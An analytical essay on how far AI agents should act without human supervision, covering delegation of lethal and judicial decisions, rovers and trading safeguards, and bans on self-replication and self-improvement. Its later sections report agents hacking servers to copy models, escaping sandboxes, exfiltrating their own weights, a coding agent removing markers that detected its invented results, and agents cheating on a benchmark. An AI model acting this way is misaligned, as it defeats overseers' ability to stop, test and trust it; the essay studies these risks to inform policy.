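For most harms, then, an identifiable person or company that can pay compensation and stop the agent is enough for accountability, provided that somebody keeps reliable records. A supervisor doesn't have to approve each act, and one who lacks the time or power to intervene adds little except someone to blame.

Even a wealthy owner can't promise to pay for everything an unstoppable agent does, because nobody can cover a loss with no limit. An owner can set aside money or buy insurance for an agent that engineers will halt within an hour of the first complaint. If nobody can halt it, the damage may keep growing after the owner's money has run out. Accountability therefore does limit how autonomous an agent can be while someone still answers for it, and a fully autonomous agent exceeds that limit, because people can't credibly answer for harm they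 have no means of ending. Matthias and Sparrow gave a different reason, but people can answer for acts they didn't foresee.

When a single act could do more damage than anyone could pay for, being able to stop the agent is not enough. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the agent may take that act. Some people would also reserve certain decisions for humans as a matter of dignity, even if the agent's owner could pay for any harm.

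## Identifying decisions that should not be delegated

Some people argue, on grounds of dignity, that a machine shouldn't decide whether to kill someone or send them to prison, even if it would decide better than a person. If they are right, no amount of testing, insurance or monitoring would make an agent fit to make those decisions.

### The argument from killing

The argument that some decisions should not be delegated to machines took shape in the debate about autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) starts from the laws of war, which require soldiers to tell fighters from civilians and to weigh civilian deaths against military gain. Asaro argues that applying these rules, unlike the rules of chess, takes interpretation every time. The rules therefore impose a duty to deliberate, which Asaro thinks a commander can pass on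 only to another responsible human.

He applies the same reasoning to courts. He sees due process as the right to question a rule, and whether it fits one's case, before someone who can understand the question. "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes", he writes, however well they perform. A machine that outperformed soldiers or judges should, in his view, only advise them. He suggests that similar arguments might apply to detention, deportation, eviction and the denial of healthcare.

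Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, took up the argument a year later. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), he asked states to pause work on such weapons. He reasoned that if it is inherently wrong for machines to decide whom to kill, no technical competence can justify the weapons.

*Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns, 2017) adds that whoever programs or activates such a weapon decides in advance and in the abstract to kill. Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature condemns people it has never met and the judge can't spare any of them.

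### Three claims inside the argument

The argument combines claims about understanding, appeal and moral weight, and each can fail without the others.

According to the claim about understanding, whoever decides should grasp what the other person stands to lose. A judge who imposes ten years in prison understands what losing ten years of life means, and a social worker who recommends removing a child from a family understands what losing a parent means. Heyns writes that machines "lack morality and mortality". A language model can describe such a loss better than many judges, so the claim depends on a difference between describing a loss and grasping it. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, makes this explicit by treating the problem as violence by something non-conscious against a conscious being. On that view, the objection would no longer apply if a machine became conscious.

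The claim about appeal is that people should be able to plead with someone who can make an exception. Heyns gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German pilot who encountered a crippled Allied bomber in December 1943. The law allowed him to shoot it down, but he escorted it to safety. A weapon set to use all the force the law permits would have fired. A parent in family court can likewise argue to the judge that the usual rule doesn't fit their case. A human hearing afterwards may be enough when a decision is reversible, but it comes too late for someone who has been killed, and it only partly repairs the harm of separating a child from its parents.

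The claim about moral weight is that somebody should have the decision on their conscience. This is separate from liability because it applies even when a killing is lawful and nobody owes compensation. Heyns thinks societies restrain themselves partly because people remember the toll killing took on them, and he points out that leaders who had lived through two world wars founded the United Nations.

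The claims can conflict in decisions to withdraw medical care. A doctor who switches off a ventilator understands the stakes and bears responsibility for the decision, but the patient may care most that their wishes are followed. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents as patients' proxies, notes that human proxies often reinterpret or override a patient's preferences under stress. Relying on an agent that reported those preferences faithfully might respect the patient more than relying on an upset relative.

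### Careless people and better outcomes

People also kill and sentence carelessly. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) cites evidence that algorithms may make better bail decisions than biased or inattentive judges. Asaro replies that a human must decide, but must also have time, training and information, since someone who presses a button for each name on a list may be no better than an automaton. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) adds that critics of autonomous weapons don't have to believe that people are good, because they argue that flawed humans designed the laws of war for flawed humans. These replies are fair, but they defend only attentive judgement, and a magistrate who decides in two minutes doesn't give a defendant understanding or a real hearing.

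A more serious objection is that the person affected may care more about the outcome than about who decides. Suppose judges wrongly imprison 50 of every 1,000 defendants and a program would wrongly imprison 30. Insisting on judges would then leave 20 more people wrongly imprisoned, and many defendants would presumably choose the program.

Heyns accepts that his position could lead to deaths, but he answers that human rights law forbids torture even when it might save lives, because the law protects more than survival. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the ban on torture stops people from sacrificing a prisoner for others, whereas a ban on the better program would sacrifice some of the defendants whose dignity it is meant to protect.

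In war, the people who gain from delegating a decision are often not the people who lose. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* describes an officer who must capture a position and can send either soldiers likely to harm civilians or a machine that reliably spares them. The paper argues that even if killing by machine expresses contempt for enemy fighters, failing to protect civilians is a graver offence against dignity. Respect for dignity can then permit using the machine, and sometimes require it. Heyns would probably reply that a single battle is too narrow a basis for judgment, because armies that leave killing to machines may fight more often over the following decades. That may be true, but it is a prediction about war, and a moral principle can't provide the evidence for it.

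### Who bears the weight

In the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), the philosopher Erich Riesen argues that a state should spare its troops the unnecessary guilt and trauma of killing, as well as unnecessary danger. He thinks autonomous weapons would do this if they obeyed the laws of war as well as human-controlled drones do. Blame for their mistakes would move to the designers, testers, commanders and regulators. Riesen thinks that spreading blame makes it less bad overall, just as it is better for 100 people to feel one unit of pain than for one person to feel 100. He adds that a robot has no life to protect, so it could take more risks to avoid killing and use non-lethal force more often.

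Riesen treats guilt only as a harm to the person who feels it. Heyns also sees it as a restraint, and guilt divided among a hundred people may not restrain any of them. Riesen answers that spreading responsibility can't make a machine more violent. But it could make people more willing to deploy one. His argument gives armies a strong reason to want autonomous weapons, but little of it concerns what they owe the people they target.

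Riesen also argues that the weapon doesn't make the decision, because it carries out judgements that people made beforehand. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes a similar point in a long exchange with critics of autonomous weapons, which ends with his *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* responds that these weapons deserve scrutiny anyway, because they change what is left for people to decide. That seems right, since a programmer who sets a rule for thousands of future cases makes a decision without considering any of the individuals it will affect.

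### Does it prove too much?

Landmines are wrong if nothing that lacks understanding may trigger a death, and fixed sentencing rules are also wrong if nobody may settle a person's fate in advance. Supporters of these principles accept the point about landmines. Asaro describes mines as precursors of autonomous weapons, and Heyns thinks many states banned them partly because they involve no human deliberation.

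Mandatory sentences are a harder case for the dignity argument. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences because they left no room to consider the individual. In 1991 it upheld a mandatory sentence of life without parole for possessing cocaine. Supporters of the dignity argument could condemn the 1991 ruling, as many lawyers do. Otherwise they have to explain why a legislature may set a sentence without considering the defendant's circumstances, while a program that considers hundreds of them may not. Voters' power to remove legislators doesn't explain the difference, because a legislature could also adopt the program.

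The idea of dignity is unclear. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, finds that writers use the word for a status nobody can lose, for social rank and for a self-respect that humiliation can destroy. Some apply it to humanity as a whole, and others only to individuals. She agrees that autonomous weapons offend against dignity, but says that other weapons that cause extreme suffering do too, and that perhaps all war does. Pop argues in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) that the usual dignity arguments either don't justify a ban or have counter-intuitive implications.

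Sharkey still supports a ban on autonomous weapons, mainly because machines can't reliably tell civilians from fighters or understand what people are doing. That reason weakens as machines improve, so *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* argues that campaigners should lead with the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions, which applies however capable machines become. But this principle is hard to define, so campaigners who lead with it give up a clearer argument.

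Perišić (2025) points out that people who oppose a total ban don't necessarily think autonomous weapons respect dignity, and asks whether both sides could agree on "meaningful human control". This standard requires a person to understand a system's critical acts and be able to determine them. Heyns accepts it, though it permits more autonomy than his rhetoric suggests. He thinks it could allow a weapon to enter a building and kill one commander whom a person has identified, if it strikes soon after launch. He would still forbid the weapon if the risk of misuse elsewhere were too high.

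### Lines the law already draws

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The article therefore mostly protects the right to appeal, and it lets people waive a human decision at the outset.

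Courts have made it harder to satisfy the rule by giving a human a nominal role. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score calculated by the German agency SCHUFA is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally makes the choice. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic when Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts. In 2025 the Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough.

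States have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but they haven't made those promises legally binding. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower because it doesn't mention the warning systems that inform the decision. If those systems raise a false alarm, a president with a few minutes to act might have formal control over the decision but little real control.

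The talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in November 2026 added little in writing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), in China's account the countries should keep AI "always under human control", and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. The 2024 sentence therefore still appears to be the most specific commitment between the two countries on nuclear use.

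### A test for the list

Existing proposals tend to reserve too many decisions for humans. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) would require a human final say or review in credit, healthcare, employment, criminal justice and essential services, which covers millions of routine decisions, far more than people could review properly. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) sorts decisions by risk and places surgical robots in the same class as autonomous weapons, even though being operated on by a robot does not violate the dignity of a patient who has agreed to the operation.

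A better test is that a decision should not be delegated if it meets two conditions. First, it takes something fundamental, such as life, liberty or a child, from a particular person who hasn't agreed to it. Second, deciding fairly requires room for exceptions, because nobody could list all the relevant circumstances in advance.

| Decision | Takes something fundamental? | Needs room for exceptions? | Reserve it for a person? |
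|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a selected person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sending someone to prison | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removing a child from a family | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withdrawing life support | Yes, unless the patient asked for it | Usually | Yes, but an AI can report the patient's wishes |
| Refusing emergency aid | Often | Often | Yes, but a machine may grant aid |
| Refusing a small loan | No | Sometimes | No, but offer human review |
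| Deploying a change to a website | No | Rarely | No |

The test treats decisions that give people something differently from decisions that take something away. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a system for distributing humanitarian aid that follows a rule of this kind. The system may rank households and queue them for human review, but it may not reject anyone. A court could similarly let a program order a prisoner's release but not their detention, as long as other safeguards protected the public.

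Reserving a decision for a person can lead to more mistakes than delegating it, even when that person is attentive. If a machine made far fewer wrongful decisions than judges do, a legislature could reasonably let defendants choose to have it decide their cases, with a human hearing any appeal. Someone who thinks judges have a duty to decide cases themselves would object that defendants can waive their own rights but can't release a judge from that duty.

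The decision to use nuclear weapons also belongs on the list, because a mistake could kill millions of people and nobody could undo it. The case for requiring a human decision doesn't depend on considering each victim's circumstances, since nobody does that before a nuclear strike, whoever orders it.

### From a list to a ban

Such a list doesn't separate fully autonomous agents from other systems. The invented firm's agent could deploy website changes for years without making a reserved decision, while SCHUFA's score came from a statistical calculation, not from an agent with goals and tools. A sentencing program could work within strict limits, with a clerk ready to switch it off, and Asaro's objection would still apply. Where the dignity argument succeeds, it rules out particular uses of machines, including simple ones, but it doesn't rule out most autonomous agents.

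To justify a ban on fully autonomous agents, supporters need more than the premise that some decisions should be reserved for people. They could argue that an agent able to act outside its limits will eventually make one of those decisions, because no list can bind it. The false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police gives this some support, since nobody had meant that agent to get involved in a murder case. But the argument applies only to agents that can reach the systems through which such decisions take effect, such as weapons, court records or hospital equipment. It also relies on the danger of losing control, which would be a reason not to build those agents even if dignity didn't matter.

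Heyns suggests a broader premise, that letting technology replace human decision-making undermines the reason why life is valuable. Taken literally, this would rule out letting an agent choose which file to open. A plausible version would have to specify which decisions matter to a human life, and that would produce another list of decisions that should not be delegated.

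## Handling settings where no human can supervise

Reserving a decision for a person makes sense only if a person can make it in time. Nobody on Earth can steer a Mars rover around a rock as the rover approaches it, and nobody can decide whether to cut the current in the first tenth of a second after a power line fails. A ban on all unsupervised machines would forbid both self-driving rovers and automatic switches, which engineers have relied on for decades.

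### Why nobody can step in

| Cause | Example | What keeps people out | What people fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Mars rover | A message takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way | Destination, forbidden areas, steepest permitted slope |
| No link | Undersea vehicle | Radio barely penetrates seawater, and sound carries little data | Route, maximum depth, faults that make it surface |
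| No link | Jammed drone | Interference drowns out the operator's signal | Whether it returns, lands or carries on |
| Speed | Grid protection | A short circuit can wreck equipment in a fraction of a second | The current at which a breaker opens |
| Speed | Implanted defibrillator | The patient faints within seconds, usually with no doctor nearby | The heart rhythms that trigger a shock |
| Speed | Close-in missile defence | The missile may be seconds away | Which speeds and directions count as a threat |
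| Speed | Automated trading | Programs send thousands of orders a second | Limits on price and quantity |

*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives an average speed of about 93 metres an hour for NASA's Perseverance rover when it drives itself. At that speed, it would cover 9 to 68 metres before engineers on Earth could see a hazard and get a stop order back to it.

In some other cases, people can't approve each action but can still intervene. A magnet held over most implanted defibrillators suspends their shocks, and a ship's crew can switch off its missile defence even though they can't review each shot. When a communication link fails, the machine does what people chose earlier. An undersea vehicle can drop a weight and float up, and a civilian drone usually flies home or lands. Some military drones instead go on to strike a target the operator picked before the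 link was jammed.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999 NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent control a working space probe, Deep Space 1. Controllers normally send a probe a timed list of commands. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the team instead gave Remote Agent goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation and running the ion engine, and let it work out the commands.

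One part of the program made a plan and another carried it out. A third compared the probe's readings with a model of how the probe should behave to diagnose faults. If a step failed, the program could try another method or a repair. If that failed too, it would abandon the plan, try to put the probe into a safe state and request a new plan.

The mission's managers narrowed these powers before the flight. They ruled out switching off the camera because they worried about how this would affect its temperature, and they cut the engine time from about four days to 12 hours so that the probe would still meet an asteroid in July. Remote Agent could reach the rest of the probe only through a piece of ordinary flight software. A single command from the ground or the probe's fault protection would shut Remote Agent off.

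The team found more than 800 bugs in six months of testing on its simulators. But on the second morning in space, Remote Agent failed to stop the engine on schedule because two processes were each waiting for the other. This had never happened in thousands of opportunities on the ground. Controllers ended the run and engineers quickly wrote a fix, but the managers refused to send it because nobody had tested it enough. Instead, they approved a new six-hour run with the old software, since the fault was unlikely to recur in so short a time and the team was ready if it did. Remote Agent met all its test objectives.

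The deadlock occurred in the part of the program that was supposed to abandon failed plans, so this fallback couldn't resolve it. A fallback is more dependable if a separate system can trigger it. The team also monitored the probe around the clock, so the experiment is better evidence about how to hand over control in stages than about how well a program runs unsupervised.

A clean test record can prove little about an agent's reliability. If a program completes 3,000 independent trials without a fault, engineers can be 95% confident only that the true fault rate is below about one in 1,000 (3/3,000), provided real conditions match the tests. The invented firm's agent takes 25,000 steps a week, so a fault rate of one in 1,000 steps would mean 25 faults a week.

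### Perseverance and its route planners

By 11 October 2026 Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres, farther than any other vehicle on another world. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) explains that planners on Earth choose the waypoints and the rover's AutoNav software finds a way between them. AutoNav maps the ground ahead, ranks possible paths and checks them for safety. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018) describes the safety check, which estimates the ground clearance, tilt and suspension angles along a path. The path passes only if every estimate is within a range engineers chose in advance. The rover must also avoid areas that planners have marked as forbidden. If it can't find an acceptable path, it stops and waits for instructions.

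According to Maimone and colleagues' figures for December 2025, the rover was free to steer around hazards for about 75% of its distance. JPL's figure of more than 90% overstates how much the rover steers itself, because it covers all the distance for which the rover used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain, including drives on which it followed a path sent from Earth.

Cautious limits slow a rover down. Engineers at first set the maximum tilt at 16 degrees, based on how a test rover had performed in pure sand. This worked for three years, until the rover reached rougher ground in March 2024 and AutoNav could no longer find acceptable paths. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, report that people then planned the drives for two months, sending the rover only as far each day as they could see was safe. The rover averaged 43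 metres per drive, compared with 130 on AutoNav drives. Engineers later changed limits such as the maximum tilt after simulating the effects, and they kept new driving features switched off until they had tested them on Earth.

The rover also has some control over its schedule. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes software that has adjusted the day's schedule since October 2023 to suit current conditions and the time each activity actually takes. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%, so even tightly limited autonomy can be worth having.

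Language models have so far had a more closely supervised role. For two drives by the Perseverance rover in December 2025, Anthropic's Claude studied images from orbit and wrote the commands for a route. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says the AI did this "without the input of human route planners". But engineers checked the commands in a simulation that covered more than 500,000 variables, and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that rover drivers adjusted the route near some sand ripples, which were clearer in ground-level photographs that Claude didn't have. The rover then drove 210 metres one day and 246 metres two days later.

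Claude did this work on Earth, where a few hours' delay for checking did no harm. Researchers who want to use learned models in rover navigation also tend to leave the final safety check to something simpler. In *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020), a learned model helps rank the paths, but a fixed check can still reject them. In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026), a language model runs a conventional route planner and explains the results but can't override the planner.

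### Trading and its circuit breakers

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager's algorithm began selling a large number of E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of American shares. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It therefore adjusted how much it sold each minute, but had no price at which to stop.

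High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts, then sold them and traded contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. If volume had risen from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, for example, the algorithm's sales would have risen from 900 to 4,500, even with no new buyers.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that prices then steadied and began to recover, even though the algorithm continued selling until 2:51. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company is praising its own safeguard, although the timing supports its claim. But the pause covered only that contract, and buyers were disappearing from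 the market for individual shares at about the same time.

*Stock Market Circuit Breakers* describes the circuit breakers that now cover the whole US stock market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., all trading stops for 15 minutes. The same happens at 13%, and a fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. A separate rule for individual shares blocks trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

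A circuit breaker responds to the price, so it can limit the damage even if nobody foresaw the cause or has identified it, and it gives people time to think. Traders and exchanges made trading fast, and regulators can slow it down. That option doesn't exist on Mars, where the delay comes from the speed of light.

Circuit breakers that respond to falling prices won't stop every faulty program. On 1 August 2012, software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million. The US financial regulator, the SEC (2013), found that Knight had limits on its total exposure, but its controls couldn't block orders that exceeded them. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Speed was only part of the problem,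 since 45 minutes is long enough for a person to switch off a program.

### From narrow machines to general-purpose agents

People did much of the work of supervising these systems in advance, by keeping the range of actions narrow, choosing a safe state for the machine to fall back on, and testing it in conditions like those it would meet. The best safeguards, such as the exchange's pause and the rover's path check, were also separate from whatever was choosing the actions. Knight's failure shows what can happen when nothing enforces an existing limit.

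Most definitions wouldn't count these systems as fully autonomous. People set the goals for Remote Agent, the rover and the selling algorithm, and none of them wrote new programs for itself. Under the working definition, a rover that nobody can stop for 20 minutes still isn't fully autonomous as long as its limits hold. Feng and colleagues' scale is the exception. It puts the rover at level 5 or beyond because users can't watch a drive live. Claude came closest to the top of Mitchell and colleagues' table because it wrote new code for the rover, but people reviewed that code before sending it.

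Supervising a general-purpose agent in advance is much harder. Engineers can measure a slope's angle and reject any path that is too steep, but they have no similar way to measure whether an email will mislead someone or a new program will leak data. A rover can also usually stop without harm, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave it unusable. A firm that replaces its agent's model every few months also has to start testing again each time.

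The agent may also try to get around its limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents searched for and found ways out of their sandbox, whereas AutoNav doesn't look for ways around its tilt limit.

A developer who can't list an agent's possible actions can still restrict what it can reach, with measures such as withholding internet access and passwords and capping its spending. This works as long as the agent can't get past the barriers. Distance can be a very effective barrier. Anthropic imagines machines that explore moons such as Europa and Titan without waiting for human input, and a general-purpose agent on such a probe could do little harm to anyone on Earth if its only link was to mission control. It could still waste an expensive mission or contaminate a moon that might have life, so the case for sending it would depend on what else it could reach.

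### Which settings justify an exception

Opponents of a ban can fairly use rovers, undersea vehicles on scientific surveys, grid protection and defibrillators to refute any rule that a person must be able to step in at every moment. Under such a rule, heart patients would die before a doctor could approve a shock, and rovers would be limited to much shorter drives. These cases don't refute the narrower position of Mitchell and colleagues, who object to systems that act beyond predefined constraints, because these machines are useful within their constraints.

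Supporters of restraint conclude that only bounded systems should operate where nobody can supervise them. They are right about general-purpose agents with access to the internet or other people's systems, since nobody has shown that limits set in advance will reliably constrain them. Automated trading is acceptable with enforced limits on each firm and circuit breakers across the market. These safeguards are needed because a faulty program can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Missile defence is easier to justify when it fires only at incoming missiles and the crew can switch it off. A drone that loses its link to jamming may fly home or land by itself, but it shouldn't choose a person to kill, because the reasons for leaving that decision to a human still apply.

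The exception shouldn't cover organisations that could supervise an agent but would rather not pay for it, or that have made their agents too fast to watch. The invented firm can afford to have an engineer watch its agent around the clock. If it sent everyone home for the weekend and let the agent deploy changes as usual, about three harmful faults would go live by Monday. It could instead let the agent restore an earlier version of the website over the weekend, and hold new changes until somebody was back at work.

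## Choosing which capabilities to prohibit

A ban on every machine that runs unsupervised would cover Mars rovers and implanted defibrillators, so many proposals prohibit particular capabilities instead. Three of these affect whether people can stop an agent: copying itself, improving itself, and earning and spending money to keep itself running. Switching off one machine doesn't stop an agent that has copies running elsewhere. Safety test results may not apply to an agent that has rewritten itself since the tests. An owner can't shut down an agent by refusing to pay its bills if the agent pays them itself.

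### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no system "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities". Four other red lines concern seeking undue power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks, and misleading designers or regulators about any of these. Developers would have to show that their systems won't cross the lines. IDAIS lists 25 signatories, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, and Zhang Peng, who runs the AI company Zhipu.

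The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the UN in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, "ensuring they are operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The call doesn't specify any limits, but the campaign's website gives examples without endorsing them. One would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

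Under the campaign's example, a person could authorise an agent to copy itself and then take no further part, whereas the Beijing statement also requires a person to assist. Neither wording makes clear whether ability means what a model can do when nothing stops it or what it can do under the controls around it. On the first reading, some models that anyone can download already break the rule.

With less than four weeks left in 2026, governments have not reached the agreement. The campaign had hoped that by now they would at least have started a UN resolution or launched treaty negotiations through a joint ministerial statement. The closest they have come is a call by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission on 22 September. Stanciuc reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) that the signatories want mandatory testing before release and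 ask UN members to consider a new body that would convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

On the same day, President Trump told the UN that his government would have nothing to do with what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that in late November Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop such a framework within a year. Even if they do, the framework could arrive almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline, and it would not have to prohibit anything.

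### Copying itself

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy includes the model's parameters and the software needed to run them. This is dangerous because people would then have to find and disable every copy.

Ordinary computing involves a lot of copying. Backups are copies that aren't running, and many online services start extra copies of a program when traffic rises, a job that one of the framework's tests gives to an agent. A sensible prohibition would therefore depend on where the copy runs and who approved it. The invented firm could authorise up to ten copies of its agent on its own servers, where engineers can halt them all. If the connected agent started a copy on a rented server, it would break the rule.

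The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the component skills with RepliBench, a set of tests it published in 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing a copy and keeping access to it. The tasks are simplified, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

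Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence on autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies they assessed conflicted. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of autonomous replication. They stopped looking for studies in August 2025, so they did not assess the most important test so far.

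*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Palisade, describes that test. The agents had to both break into a vulnerable server and leave a working copy of a model there.

| Agent's model | What it copied | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Another model | 16% |
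| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another model | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Itself | 33% |

The percentages leave out attempts in which the model refused. The Claude and GPT models copied an open-weight model because they have no access to their own parameters, so only the Qwen agent replicated itself in the strict sense. In a separate run, with no human intervention after the first instruction, it spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

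The targets were easy to attack. The researchers gave each one a single simple flaw, none of the usual defences, and the processors a model needs, and they told the agent where to find it. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is now probably the main obstacle to replication on the open internet.

Copies multiply only if each produces more than one further copy on average. As a rough calculation, if a copy finds k suitable machines and succeeds on each with probability p, then kp must be greater than 1. At a success rate of one in three, each copy must find more than three suitable machines. A larger Qwen model succeeded only about 6% of the time against the third target in a chain, and at that rate each copy would have to find about 16. Only a small share of servers on the internet have the right processors, and most of those presumably have better defences.

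The agents were also following instructions. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. But models have tried to copy out their own parameters in experiments that gave them a reason to, so it is unwise to rely on models not trying without being told to.

A company could detect unauthorised copies by keeping a register of approved ones and watching for unusual processor use or very large file transfers. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, so stealing a model that size would take about five days if its developer let only one gigabyte an hour leave the servers. Limiting transfers wouldn't work for open-weight models, and in some runs the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face, as thousands of legitimate users do. Companies may also notice too late, because each copy took 30 to 60 minutes and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten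 days for companies to detect an intrusion.

### Improving itself

A prohibition on self-improvement could cover changes to the model's parameters, changes to its scaffold, or the creation of a better successor. The worry is that every change makes earlier safety tests less informative, and that a series of rapid changes could leave testers far behind. But a ban on any change would also forbid routine retraining and the notes that many coding agents save, which affect how they work next time.

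Agents can already make useful changes to their scaffolds. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let a coding agent repeatedly rewrite its own software. Over about two weeks, its score on a standard test of program repair rose from 20% to 50% with the same underlying model. The researchers also asked the agent to stop inventing test results, and one version responded by removing the markers they used to detect invented results. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gain, from 17% to 53% on part of the same test. *Hyperagents* (2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, also lets the agent rewrite the procedure that proposes the changes, and some of those improvements carried over to other kinds of tasks.

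Improving the model itself is harder. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours and one powerful processor to turn raw language models into useful ones. The best agent's models scored 23.2% on average, compared with 51.1% for the original developers' own trained versions. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model someone else had trained. The gap has probably narrowed since March, because agents have improved quickly.

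AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, including code used to build its successors, and this is a hard case for any prohibition. It doesn't break the Beijing rule as long as people choose the projects, take part in the work and approve the results. But no particular share of AI-written code marks the point at which a system starts to improve itself, because that share doesn't measure how much control people have. A researcher may set the direction without writing any code, and a person's approval of every file may have become a formality.

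The pressure to skip human testing will grow as agents get faster. Suppose a laboratory needs 60 days to develop a better model and 10 more for people to test it. If agents make development 12 times faster and testing still takes 10 days, the cycle falls from 70 days to 15. Skipping the tests would then shorten the cycle by two thirds, compared with a seventh before the speedup.

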